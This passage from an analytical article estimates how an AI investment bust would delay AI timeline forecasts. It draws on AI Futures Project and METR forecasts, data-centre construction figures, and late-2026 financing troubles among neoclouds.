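A bust on this scale hardly affects a scenario that ends in 2027, but it delays a 2030 date by three to five years. The longer delays are probably underestimates, because the calculation doesn't account for old chips being retired. Unlike railway track or fibre, many of the chips in use in 2027 would be worn out or obsolete before a long slump ended. Cheaper compute for the leading labs would shorten the delays.

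Unlike the railway companies and many of the telecom companies, which had no other business, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft could sustain roughly their present AI spending from their own cash flow. A fall of three-quarters in their spending would therefore require them to lose confidence in AI. A fall of half is easier to imagine, particularly for neoclouds.

### What forecasters say a bust would do

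Forecasters mostly agree that a lasting fall in investment would slow AI, but few put a number on the delay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies may cut investment sharply if revenue disappoints, which would leave progress more dependent on better algorithms. A discussion on the writer Benjamin Todd's blog adds that fewer people would join the field, which would slow work on algorithms too. It also notes that share prices could crash without investment falling much. The investor Ruchir Sharma, quoted in The Week's *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (2026), thinks the damage would be "severe but not permanent" and that AI would keep advancing.

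The AI Futures Project's model already allows for slower growth in compute and research staff in later years. In an online reply, the project explained that this spreads its uncertainty over more years if AI takes longer than expected. A fall in financing would therefore add most to the long end of its forecast.

The project's near-term dates have moved earlier during the sell-off. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose it. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development substantially. It includes no condition about financing, but one would make little difference to these dates because the money for 2027 is mostly in place.

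Later forecasts, such as the one in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), are more exposed because they leave several years in which a bust could do damage. According to the same note, one uncertain setting in the AI Futures Project's model, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, can move the predicted date of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Even a railway-sized bust would move the dates far less, so financing is a real source of uncertainty but probably not the largest.

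### What the sell-off has changed so far

By early December 2026 the sell-off had cut some borrowers off from financing without clearly reducing orders for chips and servers. Dell raised its annual forecasts for the third time this year and HPE raised its revenue outlook, but both companies' shares fell, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. OpenAI's flat revenue set off another fall in chip shares, although NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?* notes that slower growth at one large customer does not necessarily mean fewer chip orders across the industry.

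Developers started building 8.4 gigawatts of American data centres in the third quarter, 28% less than in the second, a decline that came before the sell-off began. In October they started 4.6 gigawatts, the second-highest monthly total on record, and if November and December matched it, the fourth quarter would be the busiest ever. Cleanview says it is too early to identify a trend. Three very large buildings, all for large AI or cloud companies, accounted for about a third of October's total.

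Smaller companies have lost access to some funding. The chief executive of the neocloud Nebius described some sources of capital as "temporarily closed". DayOne, a data-centre operator in Singapore, paused a share sale of up to $5 billion, and two other companies withdrew or delayed theirs, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore-based DayOne is said to pause US IPO plans*. Some industry executives expect the number of neoclouds to fall from hundreds to between seven and ten, iNews24 reports. If the survivors and the hyperscalers take over the failed companies' sites, the loss of computing power could be fairly small.

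The effect on 2028 may be larger. After the midterm elections, analysts at UBS estimated that construction pauses could put about 30% of the American capacity due in 2028 at risk, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). If the whole world lost 30% of that year's new chips, it would reach the total stock of chips expected at the end of 2028 two or three months late. The delay would be shorter if the loss were limited to the United States.

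None of the leading labs appears to have cut a training run for lack of money. A shortage of money would take time to show up in their plans, because companies order chips in advance and install them one or two quarters after the manufacturers sell them. The first sign of a financing delay would more likely be lower capex guidance for 2027 when the cloud companies report their results in January and February.
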